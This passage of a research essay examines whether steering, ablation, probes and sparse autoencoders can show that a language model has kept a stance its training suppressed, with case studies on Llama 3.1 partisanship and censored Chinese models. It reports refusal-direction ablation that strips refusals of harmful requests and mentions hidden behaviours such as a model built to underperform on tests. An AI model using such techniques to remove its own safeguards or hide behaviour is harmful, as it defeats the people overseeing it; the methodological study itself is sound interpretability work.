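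The developer of the advertising model can use the early version to measure the natural gap between requests that drew an objection and matched requests that did not, then report α as a multiple of that gap. An objection that returns at twice the gap could plausibly be the old one, but at 50 times the gap, the steering has probably produced the words in some other way.

### Installing a stance and releasing one

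Adding a stance direction pushes the model towards a view whether or not it had that view before, so expressing the view under steering doesn't show that the model had been withholding it. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude, after which it brought up the bridge in conversations about pizza and maths.

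Steering can install political views about as easily. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov and colleagues steered 256 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B along differences of means computed from 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts in English. The model then responded to the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that scores answers on an economic and a social axis. Steering moved the answers left or right, depending on its direction, for all 11 wordings of the prompt. The same directions also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, so they capture more than English vocabulary. But the model can't have been hiding both a left-wing and a right-wing outlook, so a political opinion that appears under this kind of steering is little evidence that the model already held it.

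Bas and Novak's results suggest that stances may be among the easier things to install with steering. On their 100-point scale, steering scored 90.8 for personality traits, slightly better than prompting the same model (87.9). For public figures such as Marie Curie, it scored 51.4, against 89.1 for prompting. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a disposition but can't supply specific knowledge. The ranking was not fully consistent, though. Personality traits scored higher than stock characters such as pirates in the main comparison, but peaked lower when the researchers varied the steering strength. Public figures scored lowest both times.

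Steering could probably induce a general objection to political advertising in a model that never held one, so the objection's return is weak evidence that the model kept its stance. The return of specific reasoning would be stronger evidence. Suppose the early version often argued that undecided voters see such advertisements too late to check them, and no text used to find the steering direction contained that argument. If the steered model produced the argument, it would be unlikely to have come from the vector, although a control model might also produce it.

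Ablating a direction tied to refusal or reticence removes a barrier without specifying what the model should say next, so the content has to come from the model. A statement released this way is therefore better evidence that the model kept the stance than a statement installed by the intervention. Glass and colleagues ablated the refusal direction in five models, and the average refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 0.90 to 0.06. The effect is seldom confined to one subject. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating one direction built from 11 kinds of refused prompt reduced refusals broadly.

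The silenced advertising model does not refuse anything, so ablating refusal would probably miss whatever stops it from objecting. Subtracting the early version's average activation from the later version's, on requests that used to draw an objection, would not reliably isolate the barrier either, because removing that difference restores whatever the early version had and the later one lacks. If training erased the objection, removing the difference would put it back rather than unblock an objection the model had kept.

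The developer could more safely find the barrier using unrelated subjects. It could ask the later version to discuss films and restaurants, telling it sometimes to withhold its opinions and sometimes to be frank, and take the difference in activations between the two conditions. That direction should contain no information about political advertising. If ablating it restored objections to the requests that drew them before the suppression training, but not to matched requests, the distinction would have come from the model rather than from the direction. The method fails if the suppression training created a separate barrier for advertising alone.

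Removing the suppression can also go too far. When Chen and colleagues ablated the direction that discourages tool use, all five models used tools more than they normally would. On questions that needed current information, Llama 3.1 8B went from 2.05 tool calls per question to 3.87, and its accuracy fell from 56% to 44%. A model whose reticence has been removed might likewise find fault with everything, even harmless text such as recipes. Pretraining text also contains plenty of complaints about political advertising, so a model that never objected to it might produce some too. Released speech therefore needs to be compared with the output of a control model, just as installed speech does.

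### Comparing doses with a control model

The control model shows how much steering it takes to produce the objection in a model that never had it. Define a model's margin as the log-odds of voicing the objection, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that it does so. As an illustrative linear approximation,

$$m(\alpha) = m_0 + k\alpha$$

where m₀ is the margin without steering and k is how much each unit of steering adds. The model becomes as likely as not to speak when the margin reaches zero, at α = −m₀/k.

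Suppose both models start with log-odds of −4 for objecting, a probability of about 2%. If each unit of steering adds 1 in both models, both reach zero at α = 4, and the restored objection shows nothing about the silenced model's past. If each unit adds 2 in the silenced model and 1 in the control, the silenced model reaches zero at α = 2, and this difference from the control is the evidence about its past.

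| α | Control model: margin | Control model: probability | Silenced model: margin | Silenced model: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | −4 | 2% |
| 1 | −3 | 5% | −2 | 12% |
| 2 | −2 | 12% | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | −1 | 27% | 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 4 | 98% |

The assumption of a straight line has some experimental support. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say things typical of, for example, a narcissist or a moral nihilist. The log-odds of answering in character changed roughly linearly with steering strength, but only within a limited range. At steering strengths left out of the fit, predictions from a formula built on this assumption had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. The researchers fitted the formula to averages over many questions,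 so replies to a single request may not follow the line.

In the same formula, examples in the prompt also add to the log-odds. Someone without access to the activations could therefore try a cruder version of the test by adding more and more replies that object to other advertisements to the prompt, and counting how many it takes before each model objects too.

Several things besides a surviving stance can make the doses differ. For example, suppression training probably lowers the starting margin, m₀. If the silenced model starts at −8 and gains 2 per unit, it reaches zero at α = 4, the same dose as the control, and comparing only that dose would miss the difference in slope, k. The developer should report both m₀ and k.

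The direction may also fit one model better than the other. If it comes from the early version, it will probably fit the model trained from that version better. Suppose the control model responds just as strongly to its own objection direction, but that direction lies at 60 degrees to v. A push along v then has only half the effect, since the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, and the control's slope falls from 2 to 1. This mismatch alone would reproduce the table. To guard against it, the developer can find a direction in each model separately and check that an unrelated direction, such as one for politeness, has about the same slope in both. It also helps to measure α in standard deviations of each model's own activations along v, as Gurgurov and colleagues did for each attention head.

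Equal slopes don't prove that the stance is gone. If training cut the connection between the representation and the output, as Tam suggests happened to a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B, the silenced model could respond to steering even less than the control. A steeper slope isn't proof that the stance survived either, because early training may have connected the direction to the words of an objection, and that connection could outlast whatever used to activate the direction. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) cites earlier work in which steering acted through "dormant pathways", disconnected from where the information appeared to be.

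### Random directions, other topics and the opposite stance

Steering with a random direction of the same length shows how much effect any push of that size would have. Shih and colleagues found that this control is weak by itself. In Llama, only the vector for the right task worked, with an effect of 0.824 against at most 0.085 for four other directions of equal length. In Qwen, the right vector scored 0.544 and a random one 0.175, but three meaningful directions, including one for a different task, scored between 0.612 and 0.665. The random control alone would have made the effect in Qwen look specific to the task. For the advertising model, the developer should therefore also try directions for other stances and for general moods such as pessimism.

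Steering on unrelated topics shows whether the direction affects more than the stance. If two unit directions have a cosine of 0.5, pushing by 4 along one also pushes by 2 along the other. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a model's reading of a story towards sadness also changed its reading of how angry the story was. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) describes a correction that adjusts all the pushes together to cancel such overlaps, but in one test its advantage of 4.45 percentage points over plain steering was not statistically significant.

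Other topics that training discourages are especially useful for this check. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that suppressing features linked to deception made a model claim subjective experience more often. The steering might have weakened everything preference training taught, so the researchers repeated it on violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm prompts. They saw no general effect, though with 20 trials per topic they could have missed a modest one. If the steered advertising model objected to undecided-voter advertisements and also began to swear, the steering would have undone its training in general.

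The developer should also steer towards the opposite stance. If the silenced model defends the advertisements as readily as it objects to them, it probably has no leaning. If it does one more readily, the developer should check whether the control model does too, since models can respond unevenly to steering without having been trained to suppress a stance. When Zhang asked Llama 2 to rewrite political statements neutrally, steering to the left produced fluent progressive prose, but steering to the right often produced less coherent text.

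Researchers need to check that answers stay coherent at every steering strength and in every language, because a shift in the score is weak evidence about a model's view when many answers are unusable. In Gurgurov and colleagues' experiments, English answers stayed almost entirely usable, but in Turkish, steering to the left at α = 25 raised the average number of unusable answers from 0.6 to 32.8.

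### Whether a direction affects other tasks

If a direction represents a stance and not just a way of talking, steering along it should also affect tasks that weren't used to find it. Zhang took directions from probes trained, like those of Kim and colleagues, on imitations of American politicians, and tested them on three such tasks.

The first task was to judge whether 240 policy statements leaned liberal or conservative. Llama 2 labeled most of them conservative when steered to the left and liberal when steered to the right. Zhang interprets this as a shift in the model's own position that makes other positions seem further away. That may be right for Llama 2, where the effect had the same direction whether Zhang steered 8 attention heads or 96. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effect usually had the opposite direction, but it reversed when Zhang steered 32 heads. A shift in the model's political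 position doesn't easily explain why the effect would reverse with the number of heads steered.

Zhang then told the models to answer as a liberal or a conservative and asked whether they would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. With the liberal persona, all three models chose Biden at almost every setting. With the conservative persona, steering to the right moved Llama 3.1 towards Trump but Llama 2 towards Biden, and Qwen 2.5 barely changed. Zhang suggests that voting may depend on a separate representation.

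The prompt could also explain the liberal persona's results. An instruction to answer as a liberal probably creates a large margin for Biden, and steering could reduce that margin considerably without changing the answer. Zhang recorded only which candidate each model named. The probabilities of the two names would have shown whether steering had any effect.

In the third task, neutral rewriting, steering Llama 2 to the left or right shifted its rewrites in the same political direction, as rated by GPT-5. One left-steered rewrite of a statement about transgender pupils' privacy added a reference to "systemic oppression", although the model was told to remove bias. Steering along this direction therefore affected what the model wrote when asked for a neutral version, at least in Llama 2.

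These models had no known silenced stance, so the experiments show only how widely steering along a political direction affects their behavior. For the advertising model, the developer could steer along the objection direction while the model rates finished advertisements or chooses between two jobs. If steering brings back the words "I'd rather not" but changes nothing else, it has probably restored only a phrase.

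### When behaviour returns by another route

All these tests assume that the direction still does in the later version what it did in the early one. Glass and colleagues found that further training can break this link. They built the ablation of refusal into the weights by changing every matrix W that writes to the activations:

$$W' = W - v v^\top W$$

In two of the five models, the researchers removed only part of the direction, with a different strength at each layer. They then fine-tuned all five on a general collection of instructions and answers, roughly 0.1% of which were refusals. The edit had lowered the average refusal rate from 0.90 to 0.06, and fine-tuning raised it to 0.61. But fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in any run, so the models had evidently begun to refuse through some other mechanism, which the researchers did not identify. After reinforcement learning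 on different data, the rate stayed low, at 0.07.

The study put both edited and unedited models through the same fine-tuning. In the unedited SOLAR-10.7B, fine-tuning raised refusals from 0.60 to 0.79. The edit cut refusals from 0.60 to 0.04, and fine-tuning then brought them back to 0.62. The edited model therefore still refused less than the unedited one after the same training, although comparing 0.62 with the original 0.60 alone would suggest that the edit had lost all its effect.

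This is the reverse of the advertising case, since an edit silenced the behaviour and training brought it back, and it concerns refusal rather than a stance. But it means a direction can stay as researchers left it while the behaviour it once controlled comes to depend on something else. Glass and colleagues expect that steering along the original direction would no longer stop the recovered refusals, though they did not test this. If the same happened to the objection, steering the silenced model along the early version's direction might do nothing, even though the model could still object through another mechanism. The developer would need to look for a new direction in the later version before treating the failure as evidence that the stance is gone.

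## Partisan positions in Llama 3.1 before and after alignment training

Tam used a probe and steering to compare Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. The base version readily takes sides on American politics, while the tuned version usually sets out the arguments on each side. Tam concludes that training left the model's internal partisan structure intact but severed its connection to the text the model writes. Some of this may be right, but the evidence doesn't establish that the connection was severed, and it is doubtful that the base version held a stance in the first place.

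Meta did not set out to remove any particular political stance, so this is not suppression in the narrow sense of the advertising example. Sources also disagree about whether the training included reinforcement learning. Meta's model card, *Llama 3.1 8B*, lists supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. Tam at first called the training RLHF too, but in a later version of the paper calls it "alignment training" and states that it included no reinforcement learning.

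Meta's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes six rounds of alignment training. In each round, people compared pairs of replies, and Meta trained a reward model to predict which replies they would prefer. The language model then wrote several replies to each prompt, typically 10 to 30, and Meta fine-tuned it on the ones the reward model scored highest. Each round ended with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred replies more probable relative to rejected ones without a reinforcement learning loop. Meta also tried PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, but found that DPO needed less computing power and worked better. Calling this process reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is therefore accurate only in the loose sense that human preferences guided the training. The same rounds also taught the model a chat format, in which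 special tokens mark where each message begins and ends, so the versions before and after alignment training differ in much more than how they handle politics.

### A probe fitted on the later version

The probe comes from *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026), an earlier study of only the tuned version. Tam fitted a probe at every layer to the 190,491 congressional tweets labelled by party. The AUC was 0.53 to 0.70 in the first five layers, passed 0.92 at layer 14 and later reached about 0.945. Tam chose layer 18, where the cross-validated AUC was 0.935, because the signal had stabilised by then and enough layers remained for steering to affect the text. A difference of means at that layer reached an AUC of only 0.715, so much of the probe's accuracy probably comes from cancelling out other differences between tweets.

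Tam wrote 84 prompts to compare the two versions of the model. Most are unfinished sentences, and they cover contested policies, history, science and everyday matters such as cooking a steak. Both versions received every prompt. Each prompt's score is the dot product of its layer 18 activation h with the probe's weights ω, and a positive score is meant to indicate the Republican side.

| Scores on the 84 prompts | Base version | Tuned version |
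|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Mean | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |

The text changed along with the scores. Given "The Heritage Foundation promotes", the base version continued in the foundation's voice and praised free enterprise and limited government. The tuned version introduced the foundation as a conservative think tank and listed its positions. Tam judged the tuned version's text neutral on all 84 prompts.

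The Heritage Foundation prompt had the highest base score and accounts for more than a quarter of the variance in the base scores. It does not fully explain why the scores vary less after tuning, because without it the base scores would still have a standard deviation of about 0.20, nearly three times that of the tuned version.

It is much less clear whether the scores measure partisanship. Democrats' tweets averaged −0.086 and Republicans' tweets 0.080. The tuned version averaged 0.169 on the 84 prompts, further to the Republican side than the average Republican tweet, although the text it wrote was neutral. In the base version, the Heritage Foundation prompt scored about 12 standard deviations above the Republican average. At these scores, the probe is evidently working far outside the range of texts on which Tam fitted it.

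The probe was fitted on the tuned version of the model, then frozen and applied to the base version. Tam warns in a footnote that the base scores should therefore not be read as partisan, and that a partisan reading would need a probe trained on the base version. Tsatsos's probes worked well when carried from base models to their successors, so this one might work in the other direction, but Tam reports no test of it. A simple test would be to run the same tweets through the base version, measure the frozen probe's AUC, and fit a new probe for comparison. Without this test, nobody can say whether training strengthened, weakened or preserved the partisan signal. The probe does show that the tuned version still distinguishes Republican tweets from Democratic ones.

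The probe may also have responded to the names of partisan organisations in the prompts rather than to the model's stance, a topic confound. The highest base score came from a prompt naming the Heritage Foundation and the lowest from one naming the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The names can't fully explain the scores, because "Abortion access in America should be" names no organisation but scored −0.486, and the base version completed it with an argument for abortion rights. Tam sees a strong correlation between the scores and the slant of the base version's text but gives no coefficient. Rating all 84 completions and comparing the ratings with the scores would show how strong the correlation is, especially if the prompts that name organisations were left out.

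The chat format could explain part of the narrowing. Tam doesn't report whether the tuned version received the prompts in that format, or which token the scores came from. The tuned version's replies suggest that it did receive them in chat format. Given "Medicare for All would", it began a new sentence, "Medicare for All is a proposed healthcare reform", instead of finishing the one in the prompt. In chat format, the last token before the reply is the same for every prompt, and activations at the same token are likely to resemble each other more than activations at "would", "should be" and "promotes". The scores could therefore move closer together even if training hadn't changed anything about partisanship. A fairer comparison would give both versions the same tokens and read the scores at the same position.

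### Five features that stayed at zero

Tam used a sparse autoencoder to find out what the partisan direction consists of. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

Tam's autoencoder had 32,768 features, used 64 of them at a time, and learned them from the activations for the congressional tweets. Tam ranked the features by how much they helped to predict the author's party, then read the 30 tweets that most strongly activated each of the top-ranked ones. Five features seemed to encode recognisable political content:

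| Feature | Content of its top tweets | Party split of the top 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 9036 | Attacks on the Biden administration | 30 Republican |
| 27699 | Republican opposition rhetoric | 30 Republican |
| 27872 | Crime and inflation | 29 Republican |
| 19268 | Advocacy of progressive legislation | 30 Democratic |
| 12677 | Social justice, abortion and guns | 28 Democratic |

In the base version, these five features were active on a few of the 84 prompts. Feature 9036 responded to the Heritage Foundation prompt. Feature 12677 responded to six, including those about abortion and Planned Parenthood, but also to prompts about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car. Tam stresses that in the tuned version all five were at zero on all 84 prompts, not merely weaker.

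This type of autoencoder can't support that distinction. It keeps only the k largest feature values and sets the rest to zero, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) explains. With k at 64, a feature that ranks 65th gets the same zero as one that is absent. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) point out that when the number of active features is fixed, every new one must displace another. When they put compatible adjectives in front of nouns, as in "yellow shovel", 20% to 60% of the features active on the noun alone typically switched off. Tam could have looked at the values before the cutoff to see how close the five features were to being active.

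The tuned version's 84 prompts activated only 244 different features, compared with 706 in the base version. One of these, feature 32143, contributed most to the partisan score on every prompt except the one about steak. The tweets that activated it most strongly covered many subjects, but they typically had numbered points, cited sources and a formal tone. Of the 20 that Tam classified, 18 were by Republicans. Tam concludes that the feature reflects the formal style that training promotes. The replies are consistent with this, but the chat format's tokens might produce a similar pattern. *Breaking the Block* (2025) measured which features such tokens activate in the same tuned model. In one of its autoencoders, the token that opens a message header activated one feature at an average strength of 7.1 and the next strongest at only 0.8.

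Tam also used the dictionary to explain why the tuned version's scores centre on 0.169 and not on zero. If b is the autoencoder's constant term, zᵢ the strength of feature i, dᵢ its direction and ε the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to rebuild, the score splits into

$$h \cdot \omega = b \cdot \omega + \sum_i z_i\,(d_i \cdot \omega) + \varepsilon \cdot \omega$$

On average, the constant contributed 0.114, the features 0.041 and the error 0.013. The features nearly cancelled out, together pushing 0.232 to the Republican side and 0.191 to the Democratic side. Tam interprets the constant as the score of the average congressional tweet, and therefore as a product of the training data. But the average over all tweets must lie between the two party averages, −0.086 and 0.080, and 0.114 is above both. Either the constant is not the average tweet's score, or Tam calculated the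 two sets of scores differently. Tam is probably still right that the offset is not a Republican leaning, since the text shows none.

The dictionary, like the probe, came from the tuned version. Tam found the five features in that version's activations on tweets, so they are present there, but they may not mean the same thing in the base version. *Llama Scope* (2024) tested the opposite transfer, from base to tuned, using an autoencoder trained on the base version. Replacing layer 15 activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions raised the prediction error by 0.162 in the base version and by only 0.090 in the tuned version. That suggests the two versions have much in common, though the researchers caution that the tuned version's task may have been more tolerant of errors. Tam's dictionary is also narrower, since it was trained only on tweets.

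### A direction that exists but is not active

In the tuned model, activations vary along ω depending on whether a Republican or a Democrat wrote a tweet. This shows that the model can distinguish Republican text from Democratic text, an ability it needs to summarise a debate fairly. A direction can exist without being active on a particular prompt, so the model's activation on "Medicare for All would" may have no more than the ordinary component along ω. To hold a stance on Medicare, the model would at least have to represent that stance when the subject comes up.

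The advertising model could show the same pattern. A probe on its later version might separate essays that condemn political advertising from essays that defend it with an AUC of 0.95, as it would for any model that understood the essays. If activation along the probe's direction then stayed at its usual level whenever a customer asked for an advertisement aimed at undecided voters, the probe would have shown that the model understands objections to political advertising, but not that it holds them.

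The inactive features also count against the idea that training cut the connection between the partisan signal and the later layers. If layer 18 contains no partisan signal, there is nothing to disconnect. Training would instead have changed what activates the signal, much as Lee and colleagues found that preference training moved GPT-2's activations away from the region that triggered toxic words. However, partisan text may not depend on these five features. The base version attacked the Democrats when it completed the Medicare prompt, yet Tam mentions the anti-Biden feature as active only on the Heritage Foundation prompt.

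### Pushing along one feature at a time

Steering can test the connection more directly because it adds the signal to the activations. Tam chose two of the policy features, three features interpreted as stylistic, and the full probe direction. Tam added each to the layer 18 activations at strengths of −6, −3, 0, 3 and 6 while the model responded to 12 prompts, which produced 360 texts (6 × 5 × 12) from each version of the model.

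Tam reports that on political prompts, the base version's text shifted in the steered direction while the tuned version's stayed balanced. When steered along the anti-Biden feature, the base version completed "DEI programs in the federal government are" with "a joke", while the tuned version described the programs as "designed to promote diversity, equity, and inclusion". Steering did not change either version's advice on cooking a steak.

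The other political examples that Tam prints for the base version are weaker. When steered along the progressive feature, it generated text describing diversity programmes as "not only a moral imperative, but also a strategic necessity", but its unsteered text had already described them as "not only a good idea" but the law. Its text on abortion began with "a right, not a privilege" both with and without steering. Only "a joke" reverses what the base version generated without steering. In the tuned version, steering along the progressive feature added a mention of "historical and systemic barriers", which Tam describes as a subtle change of framing. Tam does not score the texts, so the size of the difference between the versions is unknown. People could measure it by rating the texts without knowing which version or steering direction had produced each one.

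Tam also reports that steering shifted the partisan score by exactly the same amount in both versions, and takes this to show that the tuned version's representations still respond while its text does not. But the equality follows from arithmetic. If d is the direction added and α its strength, the change in score is

$$(h + \alpha d) \cdot \omega - h \cdot \omega = \alpha\,(d \cdot \omega)$$

The activation h cancels out, so the shift would be the same in any model, including one with random weights. Tam gives the dot product as the reason for the equality. A researcher would have to measure the effect at a later layer, after the network had processed the altered activation, to learn whether the model responded. If a probe at layer 25 detected the steering in the base version but not in the tuned one, something between the steered layer and layer 25 would have blocked its effect. If the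 probe detected it equally in both versions, the block would have to come after layer 25.

The tuned version may also have needed stronger steering. At a strength of 6, the two policy features moved the score by 1.46 and 1.28, while the full probe direction moved it by 12.00. A shift of 1.46 is almost nine times the gap between the party averages on the tweets, but Shih and colleagues needed vectors many times as long as the natural difference to restore a task. If training made partisan text much less likely, steering that changes the base version's text could leave the tuned version's unchanged even with the connection intact. The full probe direction would be the obvious test. Tam steered both versions along it, but the paper prints none of the resulting text.

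### Pushing along the whole direction

The earlier study includes steered text from the tuned version, and it is partisan. Tam steered the model along ω at layer 18 on 150 prompts, using vectors 15% to 30% as long as the activation. Steered to the left, the model wrote that Medicare for All would be "more equitable and effective". Steered to the right, it predicted "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed the phrase to a Republican congressman. Tam found no source for this or several other quotations that the steered model attributed to real people, though the people named were usually from the side it was steered toward.

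The direction even affected responses to some questions without an obvious political answer. Asked for the best places to move to, the model recommended cities such as Portland and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City and Omaha when steered right, but its advice on home energy hardly changed.

Steering and ablation both had inconsistent effects. When steered to the right, the model still produced a warning against repealing Obamacare, with medical associations cited in support. On enlarging the Supreme Court, the results were almost the opposite of what was intended. The left-steered text described it as a "grave threat" to democracy, and the right-steered text contained an argument that it would be constitutional. Ablation produced a plain biography of Bernie Sanders, but the prompt "Medicare for All would" still received a conservative ending, "a step back for patient care and physician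 autonomy". Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy more than one direction, or that later layers may restore what ablation removes.

These results are hard to reconcile with a severed connection between ω and the model's output. If steering along ω can reverse what the tuned version writes about Medicare, that direction must still be able to affect the text. Tam acknowledges this in the later paper, calling the neutrality fragile and saying that other mechanisms can still exploit the direction. This leaves only the weaker claim that the tuned version doesn't use the connection under normal conditions. That claim is more plausible, but it could be true simply because the prompts no longer activate the direction.

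The chat format may again explain part of the difference between the two studies. In the earlier study, the tuned version often wrote as if it were continuing a web page. One completion began with an opinion writer's byline and a date, and another introduced a podcast episode. The model probably received those prompts as plain text. If it received the later study's prompts in chat format, its resistance to steering may depend on that format. The steering strengths are also difficult to compare, because Tam measured one set as a share of the activation's length and the other in absolute units. Steering the tuned version along ω in both formats at the same strengths would separate the effect of format from that of strength.

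As in Gurgurov and colleagues' experiments, steering along a single direction produced both conclusions, so neither text about Medicare for All is evidence of a hidden view in the model.

### Whether the base version had a stance to keep

The base version's conflicting completions on Medicare and abortion make it doubtful that the model held a partisan position before training. Its responses to other prompts add to the doubt. It called Donald Trump's presidency "a disaster for the environment", but it also wrote as the Heritage Foundation in one completion and referred to the ACLU as "we" in another. Training replaced these different speakers with one that is usually even-handed. That is a large change in behaviour, but it doesn't require the model to hide an opinion.

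The tuned version may also be less neutral than the 84 prompts suggest. Many studies have found that tuned models lean left on political questionnaires. Tam attributes this to questions that require the model to agree or disagree, whereas it can complete an unfinished sentence in a balanced way. *Whose Side Are You On?* asked nine models about politicians' posts in several formats that all allowed a neutral answer. Most of the models still tended to support posts from Ukrainian political groups and oppose those from Russia's ruling party, so forced choices can't fully explain why models take sides.

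Training may even have given Llama 3.1 8B steadier positions than it had before, along with a tendency not to state them unprompted, though Tam did not test for this. That would be nearly the opposite of suppressing a stance the base version already held. A test of suppression would have to start with a version that gives the same answer however the question is asked, and Tam's study doesn't show that the base version does.

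## Censored political history in Chinese models

Tam's base version of Llama may never have had a stance to suppress, but in Chinese language models, developers clearly did suppress something. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) describes how companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and MiniMax train their models to censor subjects including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Many of these models have public weights, so outsiders can use both probes and steering on them.

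### What a fact has that a stance lacks

A censored model may deny an event in one reply and describe it correctly in the next. The correct reply shows that the model still has the information, and anyone can check the details. Censored models are also useful test cases because no researcher created the censorship for an experiment, and behaviour that researchers implant may be unusually easy to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a method that uses activations to rank prompts by how likely they are to trigger a hidden behaviour. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the method scored 0.87 or 0.94, depending on the measure, for a model built to underperform on tests. It scored 0.30 or 0.54 for a censored Qwen2.5 model, and 0.21 or 0.22 for a DeepSeek model, where a random ranking would score 0.16.

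Much of this doesn't carry over to a stance, because there is no right answer to check a suppressed stance against. If a model that usually avoids the Tiananmen protests lists candles, the Goddess of Democracy and the photograph of Tank Man as symbols of them, it is very unlikely to have produced all three by chance. But if the silenced advertising model generates the statement that it is wrong to target undecided voters, a model that never had that stance could generate the same statement.

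The difference also affects how researchers can train a probe. They can fit a truth probe on statements about whales and apply it to statements about Tiananmen, since both are true or false. For the advertising model, the labels have to come from the early version's own objections.

These studies also lack a version of each model from before the censorship. Some of the official slant may have come from the pretraining text rather than from later training, in which case the model would be reproducing that text rather than suppressing a different account it had learned.

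### Ablating political sensitivity

Frank's probes for political sensitivity also worked on a Western model. Frank computed a direction as the difference of means between the sensitive prompts and their matched controls, then tested whether it affects answers by ablating it in Qwen3-8B, GLM-4-9B, a small model from DeepSeek's R1 series and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. Frank concludes that in all of them except Qwen3-8B, ablation removes the censorship and the model answers the question.

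The human-coded answers from those three models give this conclusion little support. The last column of the table shows Frank's results from ablating a direction for harmful requests instead.

| Answers out of 32 | No ablation | Political direction ablated | Harm direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| Partly factual | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Invented or off the subject | 5 | 4 | 2 |
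| Evasive | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Two more accurate answers and two fewer evasive ones could easily be due to chance. If the answers were independent, the gain in accuracy would be about half its standard error. There was not much censorship to remove, because nearly half the answers were accurate before ablation and one of the three models was the Western control.

Frank also ablated three control directions (sentiment, formality and a random direction) at six layers in each of five models. None of the controls consistently reduced political refusals. The largest change in each model's refusal rate ranged from 2.8 percentage points in Qwen3-8B to 8.3 in Phi-4-mini. But several models rarely refused even without ablation. The DeepSeek model refused 2 of 48 prompts, and ablating a control direction changed that count by at most 2. With so few refusals, this comparison can't show that ablating the political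 direction affects refusals differently from ablating a control.

Ablating the political direction in Qwen3-8B had a large effect, but only one of the 96 resulting answers was accurate. The model wrote about Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and about Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, a brief period in the 1950s when the Chinese government invited criticism. Frank classed 72% of the answers as confabulation, meaning fluent invention. Frank's text describes these as wrong events or wrong dates, but the coded figures for those categories are 39% and 20%. The rest was generic text that did not address the subject at all.

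Frank's explanation is that in this model the political direction also carries factual knowledge. That is plausible, and a topic confound would produce this effect. The direction separates questions about Chinese politics from other questions, so removing it may remove part of what the question is about and lead the model to write about some other famous event.

The strength of the intervention may also have caused the invented history. Subtracting an activation's component along a direction once removes it, but Frank subtracted it between 2 and 20 times. At a strength of 8, where refusals disappeared, this left a component seven times as large as the original, pointing the opposite way. Whatever the cause, what a model says after an intervention isn't necessarily content it had kept. Readers can see that Pearl Harbor is the wrong answer, but they couldn't tell from the text if ablation had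 made the advertising model invent an objection it had never held.

### One topic against eight

The effect on refusals depended heavily on which prompts were used to compute the direction. A direction based on Tiananmen alone cut refusals in Qwen3-8B from about 100% to zero, while one based on eight topics cut them only from 23.6% to about 18.4%, or from 17 to about 13 of 72 prompts. Control directions changed the count by at most two refusals.

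The two results are not directly comparable, because Frank tested the first direction on Tiananmen prompts and the second on a mixture of subjects. Frank's follow-up, *How Alignment Routes* (2026), helps to explain the gap. Of 120 prompts in 15 political categories, Qwen3-8B refused all eight about Tiananmen but only one of the other 112. A direction averaged over many subjects therefore comes mostly from prompts the model was willing to answer, and may have little to do with refusing.

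Frank used half of the Tiananmen test prompts to choose the ablation strength as well as to measure the effect. Frank repeated the test with separate prompts and reports that this confirmed the result. But the model refused none of the new test prompts even without ablation, so the repeat could not show that ablation reduces refusals. At two of the six layers, the model refused one of the eight broader prompts after ablation and none before it.

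The developer of the advertising model should therefore check first that the later version's behaviour leaves room for a measurable change. Testing more than one component is also worthwhile. In the follow-up, Frank intervened on attention heads in Phi-4-mini while it answered harmful requests. Before the intervention, all 33 replies were refusals. Intervening on the single most promising head reduced that to 32, while intervening on ten heads spread across several layers reduced it to 8. A developer who tried only the first head would have wrongly concluded that the mechanism was elsewhere.

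Directions did not transfer between models from different companies. The political direction from Qwen3-8B had a cosine of 0.004 with the one from GLM-4-9B, while two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about ±0.016. Ablating the Qwen direction in GLM-4-9B only reduced refusals from 5 to 4 out of 48. Separately trained networks have no reason to use the same coordinates, even for the same concept, so these results are weak evidence for Frank's conclusion that each company's training organises censorship differently. They do mean that a control model from another company needs its own direction.

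### From refusing to slanting the answer

A probe that detects a sensitive subject doesn't show how the model will answer questions about it. Human reviewers assessed 128 answers to sensitive questions in Chinese, 32 from each of four models whose probes had all done similarly well on Frank's held-out categories. Qwen2.5-7B gave the official line in 94% of its answers and accurate information in 3%. GLM-4-9B gave accurate information in 88% and never gave the official line. Phi-4-mini's answers were mostly evasive.

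The answers also depended on the language of the question. GLM-Z1, a reasoning model from the company behind GLM-4, answered all 32 English questions accurately and in detail, but refused some of the Chinese ones and gave slanted answers to others. This is better evidence than the ablation results that a model has kept censored facts, and it required no access to the activations. The advertising model might likewise produce objections in a language that the suppression training did not cover.

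The shift from refusals to slanted answers over successive Qwen versions did not follow a straight line.

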